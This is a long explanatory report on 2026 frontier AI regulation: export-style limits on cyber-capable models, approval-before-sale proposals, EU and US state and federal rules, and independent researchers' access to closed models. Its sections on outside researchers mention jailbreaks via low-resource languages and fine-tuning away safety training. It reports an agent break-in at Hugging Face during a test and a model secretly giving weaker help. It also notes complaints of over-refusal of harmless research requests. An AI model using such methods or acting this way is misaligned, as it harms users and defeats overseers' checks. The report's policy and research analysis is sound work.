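Officials and corporate leaders fear that foreign spies, criminals and rogue insiders will get hold of models that can find and exploit unknown software flaws. The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April gives the fear some basis. Early access would give hospitals, banks and power companies the same head start on repairs that Anthropic intended Glasswing to provide.

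A government may also choose early users better than a company would. It has information about threats that companies lack, and it doesn't need to please large customers, who CNBC says have often been among the first to get new models. But these advantages depend on officials applying a consistent standard, and outsiders can't check whether they do. Commerce's spokesman, Benno Kass, defended the June decisions partly on speed, saying the department had addressed its concerns about Anthropic in two weeks.

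OpenAI accepted the government's testing and complied with the limits on its customers, but wrote that this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from developers, security teams and partners abroad. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs in two widely used web browsers but didn't produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI still thought the model's abilities were uncertain enough to justify releasing it in stages.

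The dispute is therefore about who picks the customers in each phase. CAISI can finish testing a model and report its findings, but approving customers individually means judging every organisation that wants access. Anthropic has published criteria and still needed time to process applications after October. Officials handling the same number of requests without published criteria would probably be slower and less predictable.

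In its statement on the June Commerce order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. It objected that the order met none of those conditions, and that recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

Many security professionals took Anthropic's side. On 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the restrictions. It soon had 126 signatories, including at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. They argued that the Amazon technique only let people review code for flaws, which other models could also do, and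 that Chinese open-weight models were just months behind. They wanted restrictions based on scientific evidence and a democratic process.

The letter's claim that several other models can do the same work conflicts with its claim that defenders badly need Mythos-class models. If other models can do the work, defenders lost little when Fable 5 disappeared. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, also said the letter contradicted itself, and added that most defenders couldn't use Mythos anyway because Glasswing was closed to them. Fable 5 was open to them, but its safeguards blocked most security work. The most persuasive part of the letter is its request for evidence and a fair process, which doesn't depend on how good the models are.

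EFF objects on free-speech grounds. In the 1990s it fought export controls on encryption software and helped establish in American courts that the First Amendment protects computer code as speech. EFF argues that controls on AI models raise the same concerns, especially when officials impose them without clear standards. The comparison is weaker for a closed model, because programmers in the encryption cases wanted to publish their code, whereas Anthropic keeps its code and weights secret and sells answers. The best argument against treating access to Fable as an export is that users never receive the code, but that also makes "code is speech" harder to apply. A court might still find that the First Amendment protects a user's conversation with a model.

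EFF also suspects that the government was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. In August, a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation, but in September an appeals court upheld a parallel one. These events don't prove that the Commerce order had the same motive, and OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon, also had to limit its release that month. But the government asked OpenAI to delay a launch and forced Anthropic to withdraw a product, and without published criteria nobody can tell whether a difference in risk explains the different treatment.

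### Early access for other governments

Britain relies on developers' consent to test their models. AISI helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic, but it couldn't insist on access to Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic declined to provide it in September. The British public does learn more from the testing, because AISI has kept publishing results.

AISI's agreements couldn't protect its access from US government decisions either. The Commerce order covered every foreign person, with no exception for allied governments, and Anthropic's shutdown applied to all customers. While the order was in force, a foreign agency that wanted either model needed the consent of both the US government and the company.

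The European Union's AI Office can demand access to models to evaluate them, but that power doesn't entitle European security agencies to use a model for their own defence. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and NATO had reportedly joined Glasswing by the start of June, before Mythos 5 existed, so they presumably received Mythos Preview. The Commerce order didn't name that model, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so both bodies could apparently keep using it.

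They had no such assurance about newer models. Lutnick's list of 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 only for US institutions, and other governments didn't know when they would get it. Semafor reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated by their new dependence on decisions in Washington. In early August they were still guessing how the administration would apply its framework, because only the companies taking part could see the details.

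## Review as a legal condition of sale

The Commerce Department's June order took two AI models off the market after customers had started using them. Lawmakers could instead require a developer to satisfy outside examiners before it sells a model, as makers of new medicines must. Neither American nor EU law requires this for frontier models. The EU and three US states have passed weaker requirements, and some bills now before Congress would let the government keep a model off the market.

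### Why medical devices became the example

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) made an early case for making review a legal condition of sale. The institute, a London research body that studies how AI affects society, interviewed 20 experts and reviewed the literature to see what AI regulators could learn from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The report covers foundation models, which are general-purpose models, including frontier models, that other companies build products on.

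The FDA has judged new, complicated and sometimes lethal products for more than a century. It sorts medical devices by risk, and the highest class, Class III, includes pacemakers. The institute concluded that foundation models were at least as complex as Class III devices, more novel, and possibly just as dangerous. A fault could also spread much further, because many products rely on the same model. The comparison of dangers was a judgement, since the institute also found that the exact risks were unclear and that methods for modelling them were poor or missing.

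An approval gate is a point in development that a company may not pass without the regulator's permission. The FDA has one gate before a company tests a risky product on people and another before it sells the product. The institute wanted AI regulators to copy these gates and several other features of the FDA's system. The FDA gives riskier and more novel products more scrutiny. It deals with the company throughout development and agrees with it on how to run the tests, which makes it harder for the company to pick the most flattering test afterwards. It also has legal powers to see trial results and patient data, and can inspect a company's systems at will.

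When review is a legal condition of sale, as it is with the FDA, the company carries the burden of proof, and its product stays off the market unless the agency acts. Fable 5, by contrast, would have stayed on sale in June if Commerce Department officials had done nothing.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation. The regulator requires a company to run tests and uses the results to decide whether the company may continue. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the tests and the veto strengthen each other. A company needs results the regulator will accept, so it tests more and follows the regulator's methods more closely. It also has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, because its newest products earn the most and each one needs approval. That incentive would probably apply to AI companies too, since they replace their best models every few months.

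### One model's path through the gates

Suppose a developer is about to train a large model that a software firm wants to use in a tool to help hospital staff decide which patients to see first. Under the Ada Lovelace Institute's recommendations, the developer would notify the regulator before the training run and document the training data. It would also describe the model's abilities and risks, including any planned or foreseeable changes.

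The developer couldn't sell the model until the regulator approved it. Outside auditors would first examine the model through structured access to it and related components, and might test it in a sandbox, a controlled trial in realistic conditions. The regulator would then read the audit, review the important safety evidence itself, and decide whether the developer had shown that the model was safe enough.

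The hospital tool would need another approval, because medicine is a high-risk use. The agency that already regulates the field, here the FDA, would decide whether to allow the model for this purpose. The software firm would have to tell staff and patients which model the tool runs on and whether they can opt out.

After the launch, both companies would report incidents, including near misses. If a nurse noticed that the tool kept placing stroke patients too low in the queue, she could complain to the companies, and perhaps to an AI ombudsman. The companies would have to restrict, suspend or retire the model if it proved harmful.

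A regulator doing all this would need a lot of money, and the institute suggested that the largest developers could pay part of it. For comparison, it cited Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, with annual revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff, and its nuclear regulator, with about £90 million and 700 staff. It thought an EU agency for AI should have much more, because the EU is over six times the size of the UK. Multiplying those two budgets by six gives £540–840 million a year.

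The institute also listed weaknesses in its own proposal. Compliance costs could drive out small developers and help large ones, so the institute suggested lighter rules for companies with fewer users. The FDA mostly judges a device for a narrow purpose, while a foundation model has thousands of uses. Regulators in a new field also tend to rely on the industry's experts, who may have conflicts of interest.

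The model itself needs approval at the point of sale, where the institute thought risks could most obviously spread. This is too late for some dangers. In 2026, OpenAI agents using an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). By that stage, the developer in the hospital example would have told the regulator about its training run but wouldn't yet have needed anyone's permission.

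### Testing a model and testing a product

Seven months after proposing the gate, the Ada Lovelace Institute published *Under the radar?* (2024), a more sceptical study of the tests that a regulator would rely on. Researchers interviewed 16 people from AI companies, evaluation firms, universities and civil society. They found that tests were voluntary and that companies largely decided which ones to run. Evaluators without an existing relationship with a company struggled to get access. Some interviewees said that the results did not always change what a company did or whether it released a model.

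The study also concluded that testing a model can't establish that products built on it are safe. In the hospital example, the model might rank patients well in a laboratory and still do harm because the software cut off the end of long case notes, or because tired staff stopped questioning the model's answers. A small change by the software firm, such as fine-tuning the model on the firm's own records, could make the model behave unpredictably or override its safety training. The institute therefore wanted regulators to test products in context and monitor them after sale.

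The institute ranked three possible uses of evaluations by how workable they were at the time. Exploring risks to inform policy came first, investigating a particular model or company came second, and licensing, in which a model must pass tests before sale, came last. The institute still thought regulators should be able to block releases that appear unsafe. Together, the two studies support giving a regulator a veto but suggest that it would often have to use that veto on limited evidence.

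Some of this has improved since 2024, as METR's access at Anthropic shows, but outside testing of models before release is still mostly voluntary.

### Objections from scholars of drug regulation

Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA's power over drugs, thinks approval regulation works for medicines because of conditions that AI may not meet. He and Ezell first point out that a molecule stays the same after approval, while a model's behaviour can change when somebody fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools. A regulator therefore has to work out when a changed model counts as a new one and whether evidence about one version applies to another.

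Under the July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer makes a "substantial modification" when it significantly changes how it deploys a model and the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Examples include releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune the model. Officials would have 180 days to write detailed criteria. The definition covers changes by the developer, but not everything a customer might build around the model afterwards.

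Measuring the risk is harder. Drug regulators know many of the things that can go wrong, such as liver damage, and how to estimate their likelihood. If 3,000 patients take a drug in trials and none of them suffers liver failure, the true rate among similar patients is probably below one in 1,000. A reviewer can do the same calculation for a model's answers, but the result is less informative because some users, unlike patients, deliberately search for failures that the testers missed.

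AI may also cause harms that nobody has thought to test for. Carpenter and Ezell give an example from banking, where regulators' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave well during tests and differently afterwards. But Carpenter and Ezell warn that being able to imagine a catastrophe doesn't by itself justify the most restrictive rule.

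One reply is that medicine didn't start out with good tests either. Carpenter and Ezell themselves describe how the FDA's standards developed together with pharmacology and experimental methods. If AI regulators wait for mature tests before they require any, companies will have less reason to develop them. Regulators could also start with abilities that testers can already measure. AISI can test whether a model takes over a simulated company network, even if nobody can say how likely the model is to cause a disaster. But such tests don't fully measure risk, which also depends on safeguards, users and defenders.

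Another objection is that regulators may not see what developers are doing. A secret drug is hard to test because trials involve hospitals, patients and outside statisticians, and harder to sell because American insurers normally pay only for products on their lists. A developer can train and test a model without telling anyone. Even the FDA loses track of some work. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs that the agency approved in 2008, for which companies had made 85 commitments to do further studies. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26.

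However, large training runs need so much computing power that data-centre operators could detect them, and only a few companies can afford them. Carpenter and Ezell accept that both facts would help a regulator, but note that cheaper training methods could make both less true. They present their objections as conditions that AI might meet later, and suggest that governments experiment with less demanding rules first.

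In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's survey of state laws, John Bailey also prefers starting with lighter requirements. He argues that mandatory transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow, and that it holds companies to their safety commitments. The pace of change is a fair argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring approval before sale, because the FDA can change what it asks of companies without a new law.

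### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act allows the developer to do the testing itself.

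The duty to bring in outside evaluators comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and applies only to companies that sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, good information security and an agreement to protect confidential material. The Code calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it, so Charnock and colleagues proposed their three access levels.

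Developers can skip the outside evaluation if a model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early, for example with an open call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint a qualified evaluator. In that second case, they must take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Both exceptions are sensible in some cases, since a minor update may not need a full review and there may be no qualified evaluators to hire. But the developer makes the safety comparison, and a model with an undetected new ability would look as safe as its predecessor. The developer also has some influence over who qualifies as an evaluator. If it required security measures that only a few large evaluators could afford, it might well find none available.

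Under the Code, a signatory may release a model only if the risks are acceptable. The signatory decides whether they are, without needing outside approval, and then explains its decision in a report to the Commission's AI Office.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and if those aren't enough to tell whether a developer has complied, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk. Access for these evaluations can include source code, which is much more than the Code guarantees to a private evaluator. The Commission can then request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

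A developer that refuses access or ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. The EU can stop a sale, but the Commission must first find a reason to act, and by then customers usually already have the model.

### What three American states require

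California and New York rely on disclosure. Their laws require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a report that covers any third-party involvement. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

New York's RAISE Act once included an audit requirement. According to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), the requirement was removed during months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence.

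Illinois kept its audit requirement and is the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

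The Illinois auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework. The audit can catch a company that promises to test for biological risks and then doesn't, but a company that promises very little can pass easily. Audits are annual, so a developer that releases a model every two months may launch several between audits.

None of the three laws requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. The penalties are small for companies of this size. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois can charge up to $3 million for repeat violations. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $3 million in about half an hour. Such a company would probably worry more about bad publicity and lawsuits.

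### The bills in Congress

A 2025 Senate bill would have barred advanced AI systems from interstate and foreign commerce until they met safety criteria, with the Department of Energy running the tests, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The bill did not become law.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three leading proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

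Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Under the July version, private bodies licensed by the government, called independent verification organisations, would judge whether a "very large" developer's safety framework, governance and risk controls were adequate. A company counts as very large if it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Smaller developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would need only a yearly audit of whether they followed their own frameworks, much as in Illinois.

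The licensing rules are meant to fix the problem of developers paying their own verifiers. A verifier would have to show that it was independent of the industry and disclose its funding. It would lose its licence if a model it had verified proved to have inadequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice. This risk gives verifiers a reason to be strict, which partly offsets their wish to keep clients.

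The standard verifiers would apply is less sound. Protection is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can estimate those probabilities. "Catastrophic" also covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A hospital tool that harmed patients one at a time would not qualify, however many it harmed. Officials could raise the bill's thresholds for size and computing power but not lower them, so they couldn't extend the bill to a small developer whose models became dangerous.

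Under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trahan published an outline of a revised version on 19 November. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

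Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill comes closest to the Ada Lovelace Institute's gate, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verification organisations would again assess the models. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That comparison fits the customer-by-customer limits on GPT-5.6, though the June executive order is voluntary. A statute would at least give developers a legal process to follow.

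The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before internal use as well as before release, so the law would cover systems like the one that attacked Hugging Face. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also make companies limit how fast their models' abilities grew. The sponsors' outline includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

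| Law or bill | Outsiders a developer must let in | What they examine | Can the government stop a sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Independent evaluators, if the developer signed the Code and no exception applies; the AI Office on demand | The model, with "appropriate" access; source code if the Commission requires it | Yes, by requesting restriction or recall, backed by fines |
| California and New York | None | Nothing; developers publish their own reports | No approval step |
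| Illinois, from 2028 | An independent auditor, every year | Whether the developer follows its own framework | No approval step |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Safety framework, governance and risk controls | Yes, if the model is dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | The model, before release | Yes, because release needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators based in the company | The model, before internal use and before release | Yes, if the model is unacceptably dangerous |

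The bills differ most in who examines the models. Private verifiers could grow faster than a government agency and pay higher salaries, but they depend on developers for business. Government evaluators avoid that problem, though the reported pause in CAISI's public reports suggests they may be less independent of politicians. None of the bills can create experienced evaluators quickly, and the EU Code's exception for developers that can't find an evaluator suggests its drafters expected a shortage.

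Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down its most powerful systems after an incident, but it would not require review before sale. The Hugging Face breach prompted the bill, but the bill might not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill applies to systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured tests, while this breach began in a test of an unreleased model. Senator Maria Cantwell, who may chair the Senate Commerce Committee next year, has proposed independent audits before release, with auditors given the access they need, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

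Developers have moved towards mandatory review, at least in public. On 30 November Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed independent safety tests, embedded evaluators and government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to build its successor. Six weeks earlier, in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) had criticised a leaked draft bill that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers as weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and said it arguably made dangerous releases harder to block than under existing law. The November proposal goes much further, but lawmakers should judge the company by the bill text it supports.

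AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that, for now, American developers' commitments to outside audits rest mainly on the voluntary accord they signed with President Trump in September. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would not start until the middle of 2028, because the draft allows 18 months to put them into effect. By comparison, Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in seven months. The main exception to the delay is the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model, which would begin almost at once.

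## Researchers who have no agreement with the developer

The laws and bills on outside review would bring hired auditors, licensed verifiers and government evaluators into AI companies. A professor, journalist or self-taught tester who wants to study a closed model uninvited usually has to sign up like any other customer. The developer doesn't choose these people and can't edit what they publish, so they have some freedoms that contracted reviewers lack. But they test the model with the developer's filters on and can't see its internals, and the developer can close their accounts for running the tests.

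*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many serious flaws that uninvited testers found after models were released. Some testers got past safeguards by writing in languages for which the models had little training data. Others removed a model's safety training through the developer's own fine-tuning service, using methods that are hard to detect.

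### Breaking the rules to test them

Usage policies generally forbid customers to make a model produce content such as hate speech or abusive images, but a tester has to try this to find out whether the safeguards work. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, point out that a developer can't easily tell a safety researcher from an attacker, because both try to exploit the same weaknesses.

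Longpre and his 22 co-authors compared the published policies of seven AI companies and drew on their own experience and informal conversations with colleagues. They knew of public-interest researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers can't tell how many suspensions there were or why they happened. They do describe the case of a co-author, the artist Reid Southen, who found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Suspended researchers can soon lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and opening a new account is hard when a company blocks their old credit card and email address.

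This is good evidence that suspensions happen and weaker evidence that they are common. Harrington and Vermeulen thought enforcement rates seemed quite low. But fear of losing an account can deter people even if suspensions are rare, and the conversations behind the 2024 paper did not include anyone who had decided not to start such research. The fear may also have affected which models people studied. Longpre and colleagues found that most of this research was on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could download and test without risking an account.

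Researchers also worry about lawsuits. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and a section of US copyright law lets them sue people who bypass technical protections. Lawyers have not settled how either law applies to someone who tricks a chatbot. In 2024 OpenAI, defending itself against a copyright suit by The New York Times, alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

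The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but a company can still sue the researcher. Much AI testing may also fall outside the policy. Ilona Cohen is the chief legal officer of HackerOne, a platform through which companies reward outsiders for reporting flaws. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, she says the department's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

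### Legal and technical safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbour, the developer agrees not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its rules for reporting flaws, which usually require researchers to keep the details confidential for about 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, it agrees to make reasonable efforts not to suspend these researchers, to hear appeals, and to restore any account it closed wrongly. The technical promise probably matters more from day to day, because a developer can end a study just by closing the researcher's account.

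In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether research was done in good faith, so either could have withdrawn protection from a researcher whose findings embarrassed it. Longpre and colleagues thought that removing this discretion was the most important condition of a legal safe harbour.

OpenAI responded first, extending its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and to academic safety research after reading a draft of the paper, though the scope was still ambiguous, according to the paper. When Harrington and Vermeulen compared six developers that August, only OpenAI and Anthropic had an explicit safe harbour for security research. They thought it was unclear whether any developer protected people who reported safety problems, such as harmful answers.

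In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue researchers over authorised work, to waive some restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if somebody else sues them over that work. It covers only AI systems the company owns or controls. HackerOne's announcement (2026) lists Anthropic as a customer but does not name any company that had adopted the terms.

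OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly kept to their own schemes. Outsiders can earn rewards through the Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March, for example by showing that hidden text hijacks one of its agents at least half the time. The program excludes jailbreaks, except in occasional private campaigns on subjects such as biological risk, which researchers must apply to join. Anthropic runs a separate bounty for jailbreaks, which also requires an application.

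Bounties pay for finding particular flaws, so they do little for a sociologist who wants to measure how often a chatbot flatters its users, or for a journalist who wants to compare what it tells different people about an election.

### What the research programmes offer

Anthropic and OpenAI also give some researchers free API credits, on terms set out in *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (Anthropic, 2026) and *Researcher Access Program FAQ* (OpenAI).

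| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Credits | $1,000, rarely more | Up to $1,000, to use within a year |
| Who qualifies | Researchers on safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority | People at universities, research organisations and nonprofits that do research |
| Decisions | Monthly, with no reply to unsuccessful applicants | Quarterly, with an email to each applicant |
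| Models | Standard public models | Public models |
| Exemption from the usage policy | Only through a close collaborator on Anthropic's staff | None, though suspended researchers can appeal |

Some kinds of research use up a grant quickly. Testing for an answer that a model gives only once in 10,000 tries means asking the same question about 30,000 times. At two cents an answer, that would cost $600, so one grant would pay for one such question. A researcher who applies to OpenAI just after a quarterly review could also wait about four months for the credits, and the company may have a newer model by then.

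Neither programme includes a technical safe harbour. Anthropic's exemption for close collaborators favours people who already know somebody at the company, a complaint Longpre and colleagues had heard about access programmes in general. The companies have been more generous to scientists who want to use models in their own work. Anthropic's AI for Science programme offered up to $20,000 in credits, according to UBC's *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025). In July 2026 OpenAI announced free access to ChatGPT's advanced features for 100,000 academics, starting with 10,000 at a limited number of universities, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026).

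Deeper access remains scarce. According to *AI labs can boost external safety research*, which lists what developers had offered by about 2024, OpenAI had offered fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and shared an experimental version for GPT-4 with a few academics. Google had released the weights of its Gemma models but gave outsiders no deep access to its frontier models. In March 2026 Anthropic still offered no fine-tuning through its own API, only a preview through Amazon's cloud service. Researchers without an agreement therefore can't fine-tune Anthropic's strongest models, although fine-tuning is the test that has revealed most about hidden abilities in open-weight models.

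### Models that change without notice

Researchers who rely on a public product also have trouble repeating their own results. A developer can update a model, retire it or add a filter between one experiment and the next. Harrington and Vermeulen found that most developers disclosed too little about versions and filters for others to reproduce a study. In special cases, Anthropic now reopens access to certain retired models on request, at the normal price.

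Claude Fable 5 showed how a hidden change to a model could mislead researchers. When Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, it disclosed in the 319-page system card that Fable would give weaker help with advanced AI development, such as building systems to train large models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but that traffic came largely from the people most likely to study AI. An academic who measured how well Fable could write training code would have published a score that was too low, and could not have known this from the answers.

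Researchers objected within hours to the covert limits on Claude Fable 5. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the policy "anti-science", and Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The company apologised and promised to make the limits visible. It now openly sends flagged requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

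A visible refusal is much better for research than a secretly weakened answer, because the researcher can report it. Still, one researcher later wrote that he had stopped using Fable for work on model designs because he feared the answers he did get were secretly worse.

### The case for giving outsiders the same models as staff

Credits and safe harbours apply to models that the public can already use. In *Model access for third-parties*, Nardo (2026) argues that outsiders working on AI safety also need the models that developers use internally. Nardo's list includes independent evaluators, academic laboratories, grant-makers and people who build defences against cyberattacks. The main purpose is to let them speed up their own work with the models, as company staff do. Nardo estimates that public models will probably lag three to six months behind the best internal ones.

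A delay of that length would matter much more if AI progress sped up sharply. Nardo illustrates this with figures from a forecasting model:

| Date | Speed-up of software research for company staff | For outsiders three months behind | For outsiders six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 3.3 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 9 times |

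The staff would have less than twice the outsiders' advantage in June 2028, but 9 to 25 times as much by February 2029. The argument for urgency therefore depends on a forecast of explosive progress. Nardo also expects the table to overstate the gap, because much of what outsiders do, such as policy work, gains less from AI than software research does.

Recent releases fit the three-to-six-month estimate fairly well, but they can't confirm it. Anthropic described Fable 5 as similar in capability to Mythos Preview, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75*. Fable reached the public nine weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and was available without interruption only after 12 weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went from a small group of partners to unrestricted release in 12 days. The full delays were longer, because each company's staff had its model before the announcement. For security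 work the delay was longer still, because independent researchers could not apply for Mythos until October.

The staff polls in METR's assessment of Anthropic are weak evidence about the speed-up, but they suggest a twofold gain over a few months, which would match the low end of Nardo's forecast.

Nardo also gave about a 10% chance that Mythos-level models would be the last generation that anyone could buy. Developers have since released stronger models to the public.

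Nardo did not expect safeguards to widen the gap much, because he had seen no complaints from outside safety researchers. Several replied with complaints. One said that cyber filters had become "a huge issue" for research on controlling AI systems. Another, who works on AI strategy at the research group Forethought, said that Fable blocked harmless requests reasonably often. A third person, however, had used about two million tokens to study small models' internals without trouble. These are only a few anecdotes, but they show that a public release doesn't give every researcher a usable model. Vetted users can get looser cyber safeguards, but nobody in the discussion knew of a similar programme for AI research.

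### Who should choose the researchers

The most common proposal is to move decisions about access away from the developer. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities, government bodies or nonprofits vet researchers and give them access through the vetting organisation's API keys. The developer could trace misuse to that organisation, which would be responsible for it. As a precedent, they cite the University of Michigan's role as intermediary for independent studies of Meta's user data. They wanted to start with the National AI Research Resource, a US government pilot that already distributed credits donated by AI companies.

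This would require a developer to provide some computing power and give up its control over who studies its models. It wouldn't have to vet each person, and it could still cut off a key. Longpre and colleagues admit that a company might accept only a few friendly partners and leave out its critics, so they wanted the government resource to help choose the partners.

A company that refused to let outsiders help decide who gets access could still publish its criteria, answer every applicant by a deadline and explain each rejection. Anthropic says it can't reply individually because it gets thousands of applications a month. If it got 3,000 and each explanation took ten minutes, the replies would take 500 hours a month, the work of about three full-time staff. That seems affordable for a company of Anthropic's size, though its reviewers would also have to defend their reasons.

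Harrington and Vermeulen's most ambitious recommendation is that governments create an independently run access programme. Europe already has something similar for social media. Under the Digital Services Act, researchers can request data from very large online platforms to study risks to society, and national regulators vet the applicants. Two campaign groups, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, have used the Act to ask Microsoft for data on how the public uses its Copilot assistant. An equivalent law for AI models would take the most control from developers, because they could no longer refuse. They would also have to prepare data they now keep private, and protect their users' privacy when sharing it.

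Giving outsiders the same models as staff would be the most expensive remedy. Nardo thinks philanthropists could pay for the computing if developers charged no markup. But money might not be enough. A small research group with excellent security would not have qualified for Project Glasswing, because it doesn't run important software or infrastructure. The US government may also now have a say in who gets access.

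### Bad actors who pose as researchers

Developers worry that a criminal could claim to be a researcher to keep an account open while looking for ways past the safeguards. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour should depend on what people do rather than who they say they are. Someone who uses a jailbreak to cause harm, or sells it instead of reporting it, would break the conditions and lose the protection.

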